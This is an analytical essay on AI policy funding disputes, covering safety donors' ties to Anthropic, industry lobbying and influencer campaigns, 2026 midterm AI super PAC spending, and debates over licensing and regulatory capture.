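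### Who spread the attacks?

After Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace of AI development, and attacks on safety groups multiplied and shifted their focus from effective altruism toward Anthropic. In a widely shared thread, Kevin Bass (2026) claimed to have found an "Anthropic Network". He wrote that Moskovitz had put Anthropic shares into Good Ventures, that Good Ventures funded METR and Tarbell, and that METR, which Amodei wanted as an outside evaluator, was therefore "on Anthropic's payroll". Three days later, Crozier (2026) made a similar accusation in the Washington Examiner article *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*.

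Bass's conclusion goes well beyond his premises. A foundation that owns shares in a company is separate from it, and Anthropic can't cut METR's budget by telling Good Ventures to stop funding it. A grantee might still hesitate to damage its funder's largest investment. The evidence for that would be METR's accounts and an evaluation in which METR went easy on Anthropic.

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), Tyler Johnston tried to find out who was spreading such claims. Johnston used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts on X from dozens of accounts, and sorted them into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", and criticizing METR. All nine had been around for some time but rose sharply after Coxon's resignation.

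Much of the activity came from accounts linked to the AI industry or the White House. Johnston lists Leading the Future, Andreessen Horowitz, the All-In podcast (which Sacks co-hosts) and Innovation Council Action, a group that campaigns against AI regulation. The White House reposted a Pentagon account's statement that America wanted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Johnston also found active critics with no known industry ties, and a few on the left who thought the safety warnings were hype meant to help AI companies.

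The study is good evidence of which accounts joined in, but weaker evidence of a coordinated campaign. Johnston searched for the attacks and had no count of everyone else who was arguing about AI that month. One would also expect a sudden rise in posts after the biggest AI story of the year. The study appeared in Model Republic, a publication of The Midas Project, which describes itself as an AI safety organization. Johnston therefore belongs to the side under attack, though he accepts that "a large number of well-funded groups" are promoting warnings about AI and deserve skepticism too.

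Model Republic has stronger evidence of payments. In *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (November 2026), Philip Dowdell identified more than 80 influencers who had probably been paid to share articles that mostly favored the AI industry. He followed their shortened links, which passed through a tracking address that only one marketing firm, Urban Legend, appears to use. According to an old copy of its terms, the firm paid creators for the clicks and sign-ups they produced. Urban Legend declined to comment.

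Dowdell found about two dozen AI-related campaigns over more than a year, and almost none of the posts were labeled as advertisements. One labeled post named Build American AI. Many of the campaigns attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" or defended chip sales to China, so they were not all about AI safety donors. Only three of the promoted articles were cautious about AI. The links don't show who hired Urban Legend.

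Some campaigns promoted articles by Jordan Schachtel, a senior policy adviser at Innovation Council Action. Schachtel also writes the newsletter The Dossier, which accused Tarbell of running a fear factory and Humans First of being a fake grassroots movement. He was working for one side of a lobbying fight when he reported on the other side's funding, and influencers probably took money to spread his work, though his facts about Zhang may still be right.

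In April 2026 a lawyer at Encode received an email from a "Michael Chen", who said he was a reporter and asked for comment on an AI bill. Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* found no trace of such a journalist. The site he claimed to write for consisted of AI-generated articles, some of them attacking the AI industry's critics. It had links to Targeted Victory, a consulting firm that works for the super PAC Leading the Future. Model Republic concluded that the super PAC "appears to be" paying for the site, but did not prove it.

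The closest connection to Sacks himself comes from a Utah company filing. In the Transformer article *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm*, Hashim (2026) reported that two of Innovation Council Action's three directors are the president and chief operating officer of Craft Ventures. A Craft spokesperson said the firm had not donated to the group and was not involved in it, and that employees could sit on nonprofit boards in their personal capacity. Transformer's ties to Tarbell give it a reason to criticize Sacks, but the filing is a public document that anyone can check.

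Pledges on both sides call for caution. Innovation Council Action, for example, promised at its launch in March 2026 to spend $100 million on the midterm elections, but according to Hashim, it set up a political action committee and then dissolved it without raising or spending any money.

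## Do the donors outspend everyone else on AI policy?

At the end of 2023 Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and a former effective altruist, told Politico that "the money is overwhelmingly lopsided." Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* explained that he was talking about support for AI policy fellows and staff members, not AI policy as a whole. He was probably right about fellows and staff. But the industry spent far more than the donors on lobbying, and in the 2026 elections the lead in spending passed from one side to the other within a few months.

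### Fellows and think tanks

In the autumn of 2023, Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington. Companies covered about 35 percent of the cost of the six-person cohort from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the equivalent of about two fellows.

The donors probably led in think tank funding too. Open Philanthropy had given $97 million to Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology alone. Politico gave no total for what AI companies pay think tanks, so this lead is unproven.

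Some researchers said the money made them careful about what they said. Two biosecurity researchers spoke to Politico anonymously because groups linked to effective altruism funded their organizations. Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers, said her superiors at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had pressed staff to study "global catastrophic biological risks" to win more Open Philanthropy grants. The center replied that its work on large-scale threats "long predated" the first of those grants, in 2016. Connell's account is one person's word against an institution's, and it concerns pandemics more than AI, but this kind of pressure is easy to imagine in a small field with one main funder.

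Hanson also said that people in technology who disagreed with the effective altruists "don't have funding or organizations to make a counter-position." This was much less accurate, since hundreds of companies and trade groups already had lobbyists working on AI.

### Lobbying

Until late 2023 the donors' groups did almost no direct lobbying. Then the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety registered their first lobbyists, as Bordelon reported in Politico's *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying* in February 2024. He traced both groups' money to funders such as Open Philanthropy and Lightspeed Grants, which Tallinn backed. The Center for AI Policy wanted Congress to make developers liable for severe harms, require permits for high-risk AI systems and let regulators pause projects in an emergency.

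Each group spent close to $100,000 on lobbying in the last three months of 2023. Their combined $200,000 was about what Open Philanthropy had paid per fellow in the first Horizon cohort.

The consumer group Public Citizen used disclosure reports to the House of Representatives to count the lobbyists on all sides. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*, found that 566 organizations made 3,410 hires of lobbyists for AI-related issues in 2023, up 120 percent in a year. Those hires involved 2,136 people, because many lobbyists work for several clients. Corporations and their allied trade groups made 85 percent of the hires. The Chamber of Commerce had the most lobbyists, with 81, followed by the software company Intuit with 64 and Microsoft with 60. Only five of the 50 biggest employers did not represent corporate interests, and neither of the two safety groups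 was among those five.

These counts exaggerate how many people were working against the safety groups. A lobbyist who mentioned AI once in a report on taxes counts as much as one who worked on nothing else. Public Citizen also counted lobbying on self-driving cars and facial recognition, and the technology industry accounted for only a fifth of the hires. Many of the companies presumably had no opinion about extinction or licensing.

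Dollar totals have the same problem. Public Citizen cites a figure from OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, that organizations lobbying on AI spent $957 million in 2023. That total covers all their lobbying, including on matters unrelated to AI, so comparing it with the safety groups' $200,000 would make the donors look misleadingly weak.

Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) reports that Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, with Microsoft, Meta and Google spending the most. The total seems to cover only outside lobbying firms, so it probably leaves out the companies' own staff. Even if the two safety groups had increased their spending tenfold and kept it up all year, their $8 million would have been about 6 percent of the 2025 total.

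The largest companies' lobbying reports show how much money they have available, though the totals cover every issue, not only AI. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta spent $5.8 million, Amazon $4.4 million and Google $3.6 million, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). Meta spent 29 times as much in those three months as the two safety groups together spent in late 2023. In the first quarter of 2026, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI employed 307 lobbyists between them, Fortune (2026) reported.

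Anthropic's lobbying is hard to classify as either safety advocacy or industry lobbying. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that the company had lobbied on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, subjects on which it often agrees with the safety groups. But it is also an AI company with products to protect. It spent $1.6 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 and $1.97 million in the second, together more than in all of 2025. OpenAI spent $1.2 million in the second quarter, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). Even if all of Anthropic's lobbying counts as safety lobbying, its half-year total was well below what Meta spent in one quarter of 2025.

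### Industry's influence beyond the lobbying reports

In May 2024, three months after his article on the safety lobbyists, Bordelon reported in Politico that their opponents were gaining influence. IBM and Meta led a loose campaign that also included Nvidia, smaller AI companies, Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. They argued that AI was more a business opportunity than an existential danger and that strict rules would hand America's lead to China.

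Bordelon's evidence of influence came from lawmakers. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who co-chaired the House's AI task force, had spent months talking with IBM and its allies. He called licensing "the wrong path" and said his colleagues were becoming more skeptical of it. His co-chair, the California Democrat Ted Lieu, had once said that advanced AI "freaked" him out, but now wanted someone to tell him exactly what harm a law would prevent.

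This is the same kind of evidence Politico offered about the effective altruists, and it has the same weakness. Lawmakers who talk to a company and then agree with it may have been inclined to agree already. Lieu had told Politico in late 2023 that he wasn't sure AI posed threats on the scale that safety groups described, so industry's campaign can't explain all of his doubts. Still, Congress did not pass a licensing law, and the change in opinion that Obernolte described favored industry.

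Much of this influence leaves no public record. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy* (2024), by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, uses expert interviews to examine how it works. Kevin Wei, a fellow at RAND, conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024. The anonymous interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, think tank staff and foundation officers. Four interviews were with people from European or British organizations. The researchers didn't approach anyone then working for a company developing general-purpose AI.

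Wei showed the experts a table of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Two of his colleagues independently sorted the transcripts by topic. Agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems officials consider, came up in 15 interviews, and advocacy, including lobbying and private dinners, came up in 13. Companies' influence over academic research came up in 10, and their control of information about their own systems in 9.

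The experts cited Microsoft, which hired a top aide to Chuck Schumer and then became the only company with two representatives at his first AI forum. They also cited a trade association that spent $25 million on advertisements about the benefits of AI, nearly nine times Open Philanthropy's first grant for the fellowship. One expert said that 77 percent of senior European Commission officials' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with AI companies and their allies.

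Most interviewees worried that industry would get weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using rules to shut out competitors, and two of them doubted this was happening. Most interviewees also thought companies had not yet captured American AI policy.

The study is useful on methods of influence, but it can't show that industry has more influence than philanthropy, because Wei and his colleagues deliberately looked only at companies. Showing interviewees a list of methods also makes them more likely to mention those methods. The study came from RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, which received money from Open Philanthropy, and its research question suited that donor. But the interviewees came from many organizations, and their view that policy had not been captured would not help anyone trying to alarm people about industry.

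### The foundations behind AI ethics

The people who accused Open Philanthropy of distorting the debate also had philanthropic backing. Deborah Raji, one of the main critics of the safety groups in Politico's reporting, was a fellow at Mozilla, whose foundation supports work on present-day harms. Vice President Kamala Harris announced in November 2023 that ten foundations had committed more than $200 million to AI in the public interest. They included Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla, Packard, the Open Society Foundations and the Omidyar Network. In October 2025 MacArthur and Omidyar led another group of ten, called Humanity AI, which promised $500 million over five years.

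These are large sums, but Humanity AI's promise averages $100 million a year, about a quarter of what Coefficient Giving gave to AI safety in 2025. The promised money also has to cover a wider range of subjects, such as education, culture and jobs. The foundations may have other AI grants outside the group, so the true gap is probably smaller. The two sides also overlap a little, since Packard has paid for meetings of leading scientists on AI risks.

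Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation who is friendly to effective altruism, told Politico that "literally billions of dollars" had gone into "DEI-style 'woke' politics" over three years. He was answering people who said that safety groups were distracting lawmakers from biased algorithms. He didn't say how much of the money was related to AI, and most of it probably wasn't.

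Lieu asked why the technology-funded groups that visited his office said so little about bias in facial recognition. The critics have a decent case that AI safety gets more money than AI ethics. That case doesn't extend to AI policy in general, because the companies that make and sell facial recognition also have lobbyists.

### The 2026 midterms

The strongest case that the donors' side outspent industry comes from the 2026 congressional elections. Super PACs focused on AI spent $72.3 million by November 6, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). Groups aligned with the industry spent $27.9 million, and groups that wanted stricter rules spent $44.4 million, or 61 percent of the total. The $44.4 million includes spending by both safety groups and those Gage calls AI populists, who care more about corporate power than about extinction.

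| Super PACs | Main donors | What they want | General election results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, $25 million | Light federal rules that override state laws | Lost all three competitive races they entered |
| Public First | Anthropic, $40 million to a linked nonprofit, with smaller gifts from its chief executive and researchers | Binding rules for the leading AI companies | Their Democrats won and most of their Republicans lost |
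| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Teachers' and professors' unions, technology workers and Democratic Party donors | To make AI money a liability for candidates | All 11 of their targets lost |

Gage took the spending figures from a tracker run by Transformer, whose publisher, the Tarbell Center, has received money from safety donors. But Transformer's *About This Tracker* cites the Federal Election Commission as the source of the data, so anyone can check them. Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) reports that Molly White, who runs a separate tracker, counted $79 million across 68 races. The two totals are close enough that Transformer's funding is not a serious reason to doubt its figures.

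The safety and populist groups took the lead only recently. In mid-April, Transformer's tracker showed the industry side ahead by $8.15 million to $3.56 million. Much of the reversal came from the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. One candidate, the state legislator Alex Bores, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, which makes large AI developers publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Public First spent about $15 million for him, roughly a third of what all the safety and populist groups spent in the whole election.

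The industry side had much more money available than it used. Leading the Future and its affiliates said in April that they had raised over $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that figure at the end of June for Public First Action, the nonprofit linked to the Public First super PACs. So the answer depends on whether one counts money raised or spent. The industry groups' spending and the $20 million or so they had left account for only about $48 million of the $140 million. Some of the rest may have been pledges, and some may have gone to affiliated groups that do not report to the commission.

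Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, reported that Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected. This was apparently a second gift, separate from the one in the table. Leading the Future received no new donations in the third quarter.

Anthropic's $40 million is also hard to count. According to Sledge, the company barred the nonprofit from spending the gift on elections. The condition keeps Anthropic's own dollars out of campaign advertising, but a nonprofit that gets millions for its other work can spend more of its remaining money on politics. Sledge mentioned no such condition on Dario Amodei's $1 million.

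Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for stricter rules on political money, included Anthropic in its $180 million total for the AI industry's political gifts. On that view, people with a stake in AI companies paid for much of both campaigns. Wimbish reported in The American Prospect that Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency executive who has invested in Anthropic, also spent $3.5 million supporting Bores.

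The unions and progressive groups behind Guardrails Alliance, including the American Federation of Teachers and the Working Families Party, can more credibly claim independence from the industry. They joined with less money than either of the big networks. Adam Green, a founding board member of Guardrails Action, a nonprofit launched alongside the super PAC, told Wimbish the aim was to turn the industry's spending "from an asset to a liability."

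Gage does not list any of the six donors from the press stories among either side's main backers. Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic, but they did not make its political gifts. The safety movement's electoral money came mostly from newer sources, and the largest was a company rather than a philanthropist.

The AI industry also spent much less than the cryptocurrency industry. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) put their combined spending at $250 million, including $170 million from cryptocurrency groups.

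The election also did not show that the bigger spender on AI gets the results it wants. The Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans, and most of the candidates that the populist groups opposed were Republicans, so many would have lost anyway. Leading the Future spent most of its general election money on safe seats. It even spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act.

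Bores lost his primary to Micah Lasher despite Public First's large spending advantage. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and by October he was calling for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

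## Do the donors stand to profit from the rules they support?

Anthropic was the largest giver on the safety side in the 2026 midterms, and Moskovitz and Tallinn were among its first investors. Critics of AI safety take facts like these as evidence of a business plan. They argue that the donors own parts of AI companies and fund groups that ask for rules only large companies can afford to follow, which drives out smaller rivals and raises the value of the donors' shares. The argument fails if any one of these claims is false, and the claim that the donors own shares is the easiest to check.

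### The ties to OpenAI

Sam Altman led a $50 million venture capital investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company, in 2016. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Politico reported the investment and the grant in its 2023 investigation and added that Adam D'Angelo sat on the boards of both Asana and OpenAI.

The two payments bought different things, although they look like an exchange of favors. Altman's investors got shares in Asana. Open Philanthropy got no shares in OpenAI, which was still a nonprofit with no shareholders, and Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said the money was for safety work. Open Philanthropy did get influence, because Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement and stayed until 2021.

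In its public write-up of the $30 million grant to OpenAI, Open Philanthropy disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, then researchers at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with its chief, Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The disclosure counts in Open Philanthropy's favor, but Karnofsky was still backing a gift to his housemates' employer.

Moskovitz later fell out with OpenAI's leaders as the organization became more of a business, according to a New York Times article that Jacobine (2026) excerpted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. If he had meant the grant to secure lasting goodwill, it failed to do so.

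### The ties to Anthropic

The links to Anthropic are closer and involve much more money. Moskovitz, an investor since the first round in 2021, was for a time a board observer, able to attend meetings but not vote. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* (2026), an article in the newsletter Inside the Black Box, describes Tallinn, who led that round, as an observer too.

Three people who worked for Open Philanthropy or led groups it funded had their own ties to the company.

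| Person | Tie to Anthropic | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Holden Karnofsky, former chief executive of Open Philanthropy | Husband of Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and a former roommate of Dario Amodei, its chief executive | Joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025 |
| Luke Muehlhauser, head of Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants | One of Anthropic's four directors in October 2023 | Left the board in May 2024 |
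| Jason Matheny, president of RAND | One of five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of its directors, from September 2023 | Left the trust in December 2023 |

Levine said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. RAND reviewed Matheny's seat for conflicts and called him a "financially disinterested trustee". So neither man stood to get rich from his position. But as a director, Muehlhauser had a duty to Anthropic while he was choosing which policy groups to fund. Matheny was a trustee in the autumn of 2023, when his staff at RAND were sending the White House draft text on how to regulate companies like Anthropic.

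Both had left within about seven months of Politico's article. Anthropic said Matheny left to prevent conflicts with RAND's policy work, which suggests the critics had found a real problem.

Karnofsky's marriage involves much more money than either seat. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* values the donations that Anthropic's co-founders have promised at $37.8 billion. If they own equal amounts, each would still have about $1.35 billion after giving that away. Karnofsky was helping to run the field's largest funder while his wife was building Anthropic. The newsletter found no evidence that his later job at the company had influenced Coefficient's grants.

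Levine may well be right that nobody involved was acting for money, but conflict-of-interest rules exist because outsiders can't check people's motives. A judge who owns shares in a company steps aside from its case even if everyone trusts the judge.

### Would licensing help the biggest companies?

Deborah Raji, the Berkeley researcher, thought that licensing would entrench the companies already on top. "There will only be a subset of companies positioned to accommodate a licensing regime," she told Politico. Her worry makes sense because many of the costs, such as lawyers, security staff and outside testers, are roughly the same for any company. A compliance bill of, say, $20 million a year would barely affect a company with $20 billion in sales but would bankrupt one with $10 million.

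Levine thought the rules Open Philanthropy's grantees wanted would create "unique hurdles and costs" for rich companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, because they applied only to the most powerful models. In his view, start-ups and independent researchers building less dangerous systems would avoid these and gain an advantage. Politico reported that many AI experts disputed this.

Levine is right about most start-ups, which build products on other companies' models or train small ones, but Raji is right about the few that want to build a top model. Those few would need a license just as they became serious rivals to Anthropic or OpenAI. Licensing could therefore cost the big companies money every year and still protect them from the competitors they fear most.

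The donors' shares would gain if the rules helped large companies by limiting competition more than they hurt them by restricting their products, but nobody has estimated either effect. A licensing authority can also refuse a license to a large company. In June 2026, export controls led Anthropic to take two of its models offline, which an investor hoping for a monopoly would not have wanted.

Safety and profit do overlap, though. Jeff Alstott's licensing plan would have left fewer companies building powerful systems. Both people who feared AI and shareholders in the remaining companies would want that, so we can't infer a supporter's motive from the rule alone.

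Senator Ted Cruz made a version of Raji's complaint from the right. In 2024 letters quoted by the Washington Examiner, he wrote that large AI companies were influencing Biden's policy "from the inside" to advance an "anti-competitive agenda", and he named Moskovitz. But Moskovitz owned less than 1 percent of Anthropic. His stake was reportedly worth $500 million when investors valued the company at about $61.5 billion. His grants may have helped his own views get a hearing in Washington, but he was in no position to speak for Anthropic.

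### What did the companies lobby for?

If the donors' companies expected to benefit from licensing, they should have supported it. In 2023 the company that asked Congress for licensing was OpenAI, in which Open Philanthropy had no shares. The donors did own part of Anthropic, but its co-founder Jack Clark opposed licensing that June because it "looks like picking winners".

California's SB 1047 was a harder test because it came close to becoming law. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down, and the state could have sued them if they broke the rules and a disaster followed. One of the bill's sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy funded.

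OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill. Anthropic first asked for changes that would weaken it, such as dropping penalties for companies whose models had not yet caused harm. After the legislature made many of those changes, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not fully endorse it. Musk, who owned a competing AI company by then, supported the bill.

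Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. One of his reasons was that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. Critics of licensing had raised a different concern, that safety rules would crush small companies.

Three of the biggest companies in AI fought a bill that the donors' grantees had sponsored, which is strong evidence that the companies did not expect to profit from it. The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. Its lukewarm support fits a company that accepts some regulation for safety's sake, but also one that had already softened the bill and saw little to lose.

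SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, was milder. It requires large developers to publish their safety policies, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies comply by following federal or European arrangements.

SB 53's full set of duties applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the law can hardly have shut out start-ups. It may have given Anthropic a small commercial advantage, since Anthropic already published the kind of policies it requires and some larger rivals had more work to do, but that is far from the monopoly critics described.

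### What did Moskovitz do with his shares?

In 2023 Moskovitz told Politico that any returns from his Anthropic investment would "be entirely redirected back into our philanthropic work". He still owned the shares until he acted on that promise.

In early 2025 Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna transferred their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit so they would not personally profit from selling it, according to an article excerpted in Jacobin. The Examiner reported that they wanted to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. Levine, speaking for the couple, would not tell the Times which nonprofit received the stake.

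Kevin Bass, who named Good Ventures as the holder, valued the shares at more than $7.7 billion and wrote that they made up most of its portfolio. The value is plausible. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that Anthropic's market value had slipped to nearly $1 trillion by late November 2026. That is about 16 times the $61.5 billion of early 2025, so a $500 million stake would have grown to roughly $8 billion without dilution from new share issues. Bass may have calculated his figure the same way. His claim about Good Ventures is unconfirmed, but private foundations must list their investments in their annual tax returns, which are public.

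The transfer is a much stronger remedy than the pledge because the couple can't legally take the money back from a charity for themselves. They may have received a tax deduction, and its size would depend on what kind of nonprofit got the shares. Apart from that, they no longer get richer from this stake when Anthropic's value rises.

On the day Anthropic listed its shares, Moskovitz said he had invested "to promote safety, not racing" and that the company and its rivals should slow down. Such a statement is easy to make, but it is an odd one from someone trying to raise the share price.

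Moskovitz's gift doesn't affect Tallinn's shares, so Tallinn has to be considered separately. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen, who helps run the donation platform Manifund, suspects that both men are "pretty leveraged into AI" (Chen, 2026).

Tallinn's grantmaking is evidence against a profit motive. According to Manifund, the priorities he sets for the Survival and Flourishing Fund include speed limits on AI, liability laws, veto committees and off-switches. A speed limit would probably reduce the value of a company whose price depends on rapid growth. This suggests that Tallinn either misjudges what would benefit his portfolio or cares more about the risk.

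### Coefficient Giving and the malaria charity

Coefficient Giving's policy of October 22, 2026, covers its future investments. According to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), some of the most important safety and biosecurity work happens at for-profit companies, and buying shares lets Coefficient support that work at scale. Coefficient will immediately give the shares to the foundation, so that by default neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures keeps a financial interest. The stated purpose is to keep Coefficient's AI policy work "credibly independent".

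Coefficient expects to make several of these investments before the end of 2027, worth hundreds of millions of dollars in total, though it will still mainly make grants. The policy applies "going forward", so it does not affect the old Anthropic stake.

Giving the shares to a malaria charity is clever, because a charity that buys bed nets has no AI policy staff and no reason to lobby on AI. But Coefficient has supported the Against Malaria Foundation for 15 years and made its largest grant to it in August 2026. If the shares did very well, Coefficient could give the charity less of its own money and spend the savings on something else, including AI safety. It could prevent this by committing to keep its malaria grants at the level it would have chosen without the shares.

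### What conflict remains when the owner can't profit?

Most donors would like to have more money to give away. If a private foundation does hold $7.7 billion in Anthropic shares, the legal minimum of about 5 percent a year would add about $385 million to what it must distribute annually. That is more than the total of all 2025 grants listed under Coefficient's AI fund. Moskovitz would not receive any of this money himself, but a rise in Anthropic's share price would let him fund much more of the work he cares about.

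Bass turned this into a theory of a machine that "cannot be turned off". As Anthropic grows, its shareholders' charities have more money for groups that warn about AI, the warnings get louder, and the demand for regulation grows. He is right that the money moves this way, but charities can stop it by selling their shares and investing in something else. Anthropic's stock market listing makes this easier once any limits on sales by early shareholders expire. Selling would be the cleanest remedy, and it would leave the charities with just as much to give.

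Grant recipients also have something to lose. Chen asked what would happen to AI safety funding if the leading AI companies lost 80 percent of their value within two years. One commenter on his questions put the odds of such a loss at 10 percent or higher. A safety group that published something very damaging about Anthropic could, in theory, shrink its own future budget.

This is a weak incentive for any one group, because a single report is unlikely to move the share price much and hundreds of grantees would share any loss. Redwood Research investigated a breach involving OpenAI's agents even though, as Stan pointed out, the next wave of safety money depends on AI companies' stock market listings.

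The incentive is stronger for the funder, who decides what hundreds of groups work on. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* summarizes an essay arguing that funding drifts toward research compatible with the companies' continued operation, and that groups whose findings imply tighter limits get less money without anyone intending it. This could be true, and would be hard to detect. One test would be to compare grants to groups that want AI development to stop with grants to groups that work alongside the companies, before and after the Anthropic stake became valuable. A gap that already existed in 2018 would have to have another cause.

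Giving away shares also doesn't remove conflicts of interest that come from friendship and marriage. Coefficient Giving requires its staff to disclose gifts worth more than $50 and to get approval before accepting any outside pay. These rules are sensible for small gifts from grantees, but they were not written for a former chief executive who works at one of the companies that grantees most often study, and whose old colleagues still choose the grants.

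Newer donors have more obvious conflicts of interest than Moskovitz now has. The OpenAI Foundation, second on Manifund's list of expected funders for 2026, owns a large stake in OpenAI. The Astralis Foundation has gone furthest to avoid such conflicts and takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, but it expects to give away only a tenth of what Coefficient does.

### Rating the companies that donors own

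SaferAI is a nonprofit that scores twelve AI companies on how well they manage risk, using 65 criteria adapted from aviation and nuclear safety. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, Tallinn is its main funder and Anthropic consistently ranks first. An Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board and has commented on its rating method. SaferAI publishes no conflict-of-interest policy.

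The newsletter puts Coefficient's total giving across all causes at $336 million, when the true figure is about $7 billion. But its account of SaferAI is easy to check against published scores. It also reports that SaferAI has downgraded Anthropic three times, from 2.2 out of 5 to the equivalent of 1.7, which a rater trying to please an investor would not usually do.

Anthropic's first-place score of 1.7 out of 5 is also weak publicity, but customers and lawmakers often notice the ranking more than the score. A biased rater could therefore mark every company harshly and still help its favorite by putting it first. A ranking from someone with no link to Tallinn would be a good check. The Future of Life Institute's safety index also put Anthropic first in 2024 and 2025, but Tallinn co-founded the institute, so its index adds little independent evidence.

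Anthropic may deserve its place in SaferAI's ratings. SaferAI could easily make that more convincing by disclosing Tallinn's shares in Anthropic next to the ratings and taking the Anthropic researcher off its advisory board.

METR, which Bass described as "on Anthropic's payroll", has tried to avoid the problem. The organization it grew out of received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022, but METR's donors now include the Pew Charitable Trusts and several foundations outside the usual network. This range of donors doesn't fit well with Bass's portrayal of METR as an evaluator that would collapse without Anthropic's stock.

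METR depends on AI companies in a different way. They let it test unreleased models voluntarily and could stop, so it might lose that access if it published a very critical report. A law requiring companies to admit outside testers would fix this problem, which donors can't fix by giving away shares.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

Dario Amodei asked for such a law in his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. He also wanted a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one, but he opposed a general pause.

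The waiting period is meant to limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. Anthropic already runs a 14-day version internally, according to *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026). Parekh describes the federal rules as a minimum, which would leave states free to set stricter ones. The plan met a "chilly reception" outside the company, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), published in National Review.

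Axios reported in December that David Sacks had called it "regulatory capture". A year earlier he had blamed safety donors for the public's distrust of AI, but this time he was criticizing a company. He had been making several arguments against Amodei since September. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), he said safety was the developers' job and that the fears were "becoming a panic". He also asked why companies needed the government's permission to slow down. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) presented that question as unanswerable.

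A company that slows down alone loses customers and staff to those that don't, so even one that sincerely wanted to slow down would prefer a rule that bound everybody. This is a problem for Amodei, because a company that only wanted less competition would prefer the same rule. Competitors that agree to hold back together all escape some competitive pressure, which is why private agreements of this kind raise antitrust concerns.

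In October, Sacks criticized a bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier system, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for the true leaders, but that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

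He has a good case about the threshold, which is a tenth of the one in Biden's executive order. A training run of that size takes about seven million hours on an Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, running at 40 percent of its top speed. At $2 an hour, that is about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up could pay. The price falls as chips improve, so a fixed threshold would catch more small companies every year.

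Amodei had answered a similar charge from Sacks in October 2025. He pointed to SB 53's revenue floor and said that harming start-ups would make no sense because they are among Anthropic's most important customers. This reply is decent, but it applies better to start-ups that buy Anthropic's models than to those that want to replace those models. Adding the same revenue floor to the federal bill would meet most of Sacks's objection.

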